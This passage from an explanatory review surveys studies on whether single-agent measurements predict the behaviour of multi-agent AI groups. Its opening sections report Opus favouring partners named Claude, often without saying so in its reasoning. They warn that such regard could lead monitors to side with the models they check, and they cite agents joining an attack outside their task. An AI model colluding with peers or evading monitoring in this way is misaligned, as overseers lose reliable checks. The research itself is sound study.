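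Overall, partners with the Opus name received money in 55% of runs and partners with the GPT name in 21%. The partner's actual model made no significant difference (37% for Opus and 39% for GPT). A divergence score based on the two models' behaviour would not have predicted this effect, because the name alone caused it. A GPT agent could therefore roughly double its chance of getting money from Opus by posing as Claude.

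The argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't easily explain this favouritism. That argument relies on both players facing the same choice, so that your decision is evidence about your partner's, but here the partner had nothing to give back. In summaries of its reasoning, Opus sometimes wrote that it could trust another copy or that the two weren't really competing. But in about 70% of the runs with a Claude partner that the researchers examined, neither the summaries nor the visible text mentioned the partner's identity. So you can't reliably detect the bias by reading what an agent writes.

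Cassel and colleagues warn that regard between models could also help misaligned agents cooperate. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and this fails if the monitor sides with the model it is meant to check. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 agents joined an attack that was outside their task. The evaluator METR found that agents joined partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. It's unclear whether this inclination came from regard for the other agents' welfare, and no study has yet shown that such regard leads current models to collude.

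As a monitor, Opus at first seemed more willing to step in when the target of hostile messages was a Claude model, but the difference didn't appear when the researchers repeated the test. Opus's favouritism over money depended on the partner's name, so hiding the name might reduce it, though an agent could still try to guess the model from its writing.

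## Do measurements of single models or pairs carry over to larger groups?

Sixteen assistants sharing a budget form 120 pairs, and all sixteen could fail together even if every pair worked well on its own. Even when models answer separately, pairwise scores can't determine how often three of them are all wrong on the same question. When agents interact, they influence each other, so a small preference can grow. An agent that would look for problems if it worked alone may not do so in a group because it assumes another agent is looking.

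The number of agents can also change each agent's incentives. Suppose each agent can put a dollar into a shared pot, which doubles before the group splits it equally. Each dollar returns 50 cents to its contributor in a group of four, but only about 3 cents in a group of 64. An agent willing to lose 50 cents to help the smaller group may therefore not contribute in the larger one, where it would lose about 97 cents.

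### How a slight preference becomes a convention

Suppose a very large group of assistants has to settle on one way of ordering jobs, by deadline or by size. At first, each assistant picks deadlines 55% of the time. In every later round, it looks at what three random others did in the last round and copies the majority. If p is the share using deadlines, the share in the next round is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

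The first term is the chance that all three others used deadlines, and the second is the chance that exactly two did. Starting from 55%, the share using deadlines rises to 57, 61, 66, 74, 83, 92 and then 98%. In a group of only 24, however, there is about a one in four chance that fewer than half of the agents would start with deadlines, and the group would then probably settle on size. With 1,000 agents, the chance that fewer than half would start with deadlines is less than 0.1%.

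An agent's first choice isn't enough to predict which convention a group will adopt. Suppose agents also use deadlines 10% of the time when two of the three others used size. A group in which 48% start with deadlines will then reach 51% after one round and continue towards 100%, even though most of its members first chose size.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of language models can amplify, create or reverse a preference. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Each agent gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five interactions and weren't told that they belonged to a larger group. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, and the study tested four models, all now old.

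Four models' first choices were nearly identical, but in groups of 24, copies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", while copies of Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ settled on "her". Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the group grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test of one or two agents would have predicted the wrong word.

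A more complete measurement of a single agent did predict the result. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for all 1,365 possible memories. They then used a mean-field calculation, which assumes that the group is so large that luck averages out:

change in x_k = −x_k + Σ x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum runs over all pairs of memories. These equations use only the recorded probabilities, and their predictions matched simulations of large groups. In the three cases checked, the simulations also agreed closely with groups that queried the models directly.

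The same equations could probably handle a group of different models, using one set of probabilities for each. Flint and colleagues didn't test this.

### Measuring an agent in the right situation

A measurement of how one agent responds to others must include whatever the agent responds to. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated political posts spreading among 1,000 agents, all running a small Mistral model. Each agent's prompt included how many accounts the agent followed and how many of those accounts had shared the post.

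The researchers asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of how many contacts an agent had and how many of them had shared a post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared would treat these cases as identical, and they got the spread wrong. Forecasts that used both numbers closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed before it spread widely.

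These agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so there was little else to measure. Longer interactions are harder to forecast. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) points out that an error in predicting one decision can change later situations.

### Groups of different models

Few of these group experiments mix models. An exception is *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which formed a group from eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each model started with its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja". At each step, a randomly chosen copy sent a label to another copy, which added it to its memory of the last 20 labels.

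In all seven families, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. With only two models, the larger one's label won 67 to 83% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But in groups of three similar-sized models from different families, the models' labels won 39, 36 and 25% of the time, close to chance.

Ranking single models by benchmark score would therefore have identified the most likely winner within a family. It would be little help in predicting whether the group works well, because agreeing on any label counts equally here. Minegishi and colleagues also calculated how strongly each model influences the group, but they fitted this number to the group runs, so it isn't a forecast of them.

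### Strategies written as code

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made large groups easier to test by having models write their strategies as programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games. The first was the game with the doubling pot. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much.

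The researchers then took a fingerprint of each strategy by recording how often it cooperated after each possible history of its opponents' moves in a game with four players and seven rounds. Between zero and three opponents can cooperate in a round, which gives four possibilities per round and 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 histories in total.

The fingerprints partly predicted how well groups would do. In the pot game, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT typically cooperated if at least one of their three opponents had. That fits the sharp fall in their groups' earnings once only about 40% of members had collective strategies.

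But the average fingerprint gave little sign that Gemini's selfish strategies would do much better than the others in this game. They cooperated after 14% of histories, compared with 8% for Claude's and 9% for GPT's, yet groups made up only of them still earned well, while GPT's earned almost the minimum. Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round, which encouraged others to keep cooperating. A breakdown by round showed this difference, but the average obscured it because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories concern the last round, when selfish strategies almost always defect.

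The fingerprints also came from games with four players. In the harvesting game, groups of four Gemini strategies did well with any mix of selfish and collective members. Groups of 64 got only halfway from the worst possible result to the best, even when every member was collective. Willis and colleagues didn't calculate how well fingerprints predict earnings, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

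Finally, they simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of users whose agents earned more. The table shows each population's final group earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
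| Contribution threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared harvest | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The available strategies were the same for both group sizes, so a score calculated from the strategies couldn't have predicted both columns of earnings without the group size. The agents couldn't communicate or recognise each other, and real assistants that can do so might cooperate more.

### Changing the mix of values

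In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how many members of a community of 25 agents held a particular value. All the agents ran GPT-4o, which is now old. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive and earned resources by working in one of three factories, which split their output among their workers. Agents could also send messages, give resources away or attack each other. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one of ten values, and measured the population's size over time.

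Removing either benevolence or concern for security from every agent made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power kept the population low. Removing respect for tradition helped the community grow, although emphasising tradition made agents cooperate more and share resources more evenly. A questionnaire could confirm that a prompt had changed a value, but it could not show how the change would affect the community.

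Some changes in the results were abrupt, occurring when about 25% of agents lacked benevolence and when about 75% had a strong concern for power. These thresholds are rough because only five proportions were tested.

The probability that two random agents hold different values would have been a poor predictor of collapse. If a quarter of the agents lack benevolence, two random agents differ on it with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, and the probability is the same if three-quarters lack it. The probability is zero if all of them lack it, as in the community that collapsed.

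Zhang and colleagues set the values by prompt and made resources scarce. Their results show that the mix of values can matter a great deal under those conditions, but not how much the existing differences between companies' models matter.

### Separate agents and one coordinator

Teams can also do worse than a single coordinator when their members are identical. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of copies with a single coordinator in three settings besides the shared computing budget. In one, four users each wanted a software fix merged before a release. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, while an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 92%.

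In another, patients contacted a fully booked clinic, and their agents had to find urgent appointments and rebook anyone they displaced. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, depending on whether a patient's information arrived in one call or several.

| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
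| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

The coordinator's score gives some idea of which models make good teams. The rank correlation between coordinator and team scores is 0.7 in both conditions, although five models are too few to rule out chance. But the coordinator's score doesn't predict how much a team loses. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4 percentage points when the information arrived in one call and 36 when it arrived in several.

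In 80% of the cases Opus missed when information arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem. Opus agents often booked the patient for a later day to avoid displacing someone else. The Opus teams' success rose from 71% to 95% across both conditions, above the coordinator's 84%, when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

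In the last setting, assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one user had a special request. Coordinators fulfilled the request about twice as often as teams. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent ordered before the message was in its context. When the researchers reran failed Opus runs, 46% succeeded with no changes, and 73% succeeded with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

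In the shared-budget setting, agents in larger teams often did nothing. About two-thirds of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only a tenth did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Paliskara and colleagues didn't report results for teams of two, but if participation falls with size, a test of two agents would overestimate participation in a team of sixteen.

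Adding a lead agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in teams of nine Claude agents, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the program couldn't meet both requirements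 and the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single Mythos agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the other task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. Neither a single agent's safety score nor its team's result on one task would have predicted the team's result on the other.

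In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had taken these steps.

This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause but doesn't prove it. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

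The experiments that changed how the teams worked are stronger evidence. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over an ordinary team. Having the manager write a document of safety requirements raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help.

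Every one of these teams would have had a divergence score of zero. To forecast their results, Srinivasan and colleagues would have needed to know whether an agent still checks the whole program when it is assigned only one part. Researchers could test this with a single agent by assigning it one part of a program and planting a fault in another. Nobody has yet shown that such a test predicts how well a team performs.

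### Dividing work among similar agents

When agents need to make different choices, their similarity can waste resources even if each choice is sensible. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one last chance to send a job to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as out of service, but the agents also received a record showing that A had just processed a job. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

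min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The best possible result is eight completed jobs. With the record, agents from four of the five models almost always chose A, so their groups completed about six jobs and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured B and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

The researchers then added a number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of completed jobs.

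| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini because their agents used the numbers to decide where to go. Sol, for example, chose B only when the number was high. Across all its groups, Sol chose A about 74% of the time whether the numbers within a group were the same or different. A score based on this overall rate would not have predicted the increase from 5.12 to 7.25 completed jobs. Predicting it requires knowing which option the model chooses for each number.

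With that level of detail, separate choices predicted the group's result very well. The agents couldn't see each other's choices, so Ezaki and colleagues could estimate how often a model chose each server under a given prompt, then calculate the expected number of completed jobs. On batches they had set aside, in the conditions where choices varied, the calculation was off by an average of 0.056 jobs. But the estimates can go out of date. On an identical prompt without the success record, Luna chose A 27% of the time in one set of runs and 52% in another.

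Ezaki and colleagues tested only groups of a single model, but their results suggest that mixing models would help. Given the same prompt with the success record, Haiku always chose A, and Gemini chose B 68% of the time. If those rates held in a mixed group, six Haiku agents would fill server A and three Gemini agents would add about 1.7 jobs on B, for a total of 7.7, more than either model achieved alone. A distance between Haiku and Gemini would show that they differ, but choosing this mix requires knowing which server each model prefers and how often it chooses that server.
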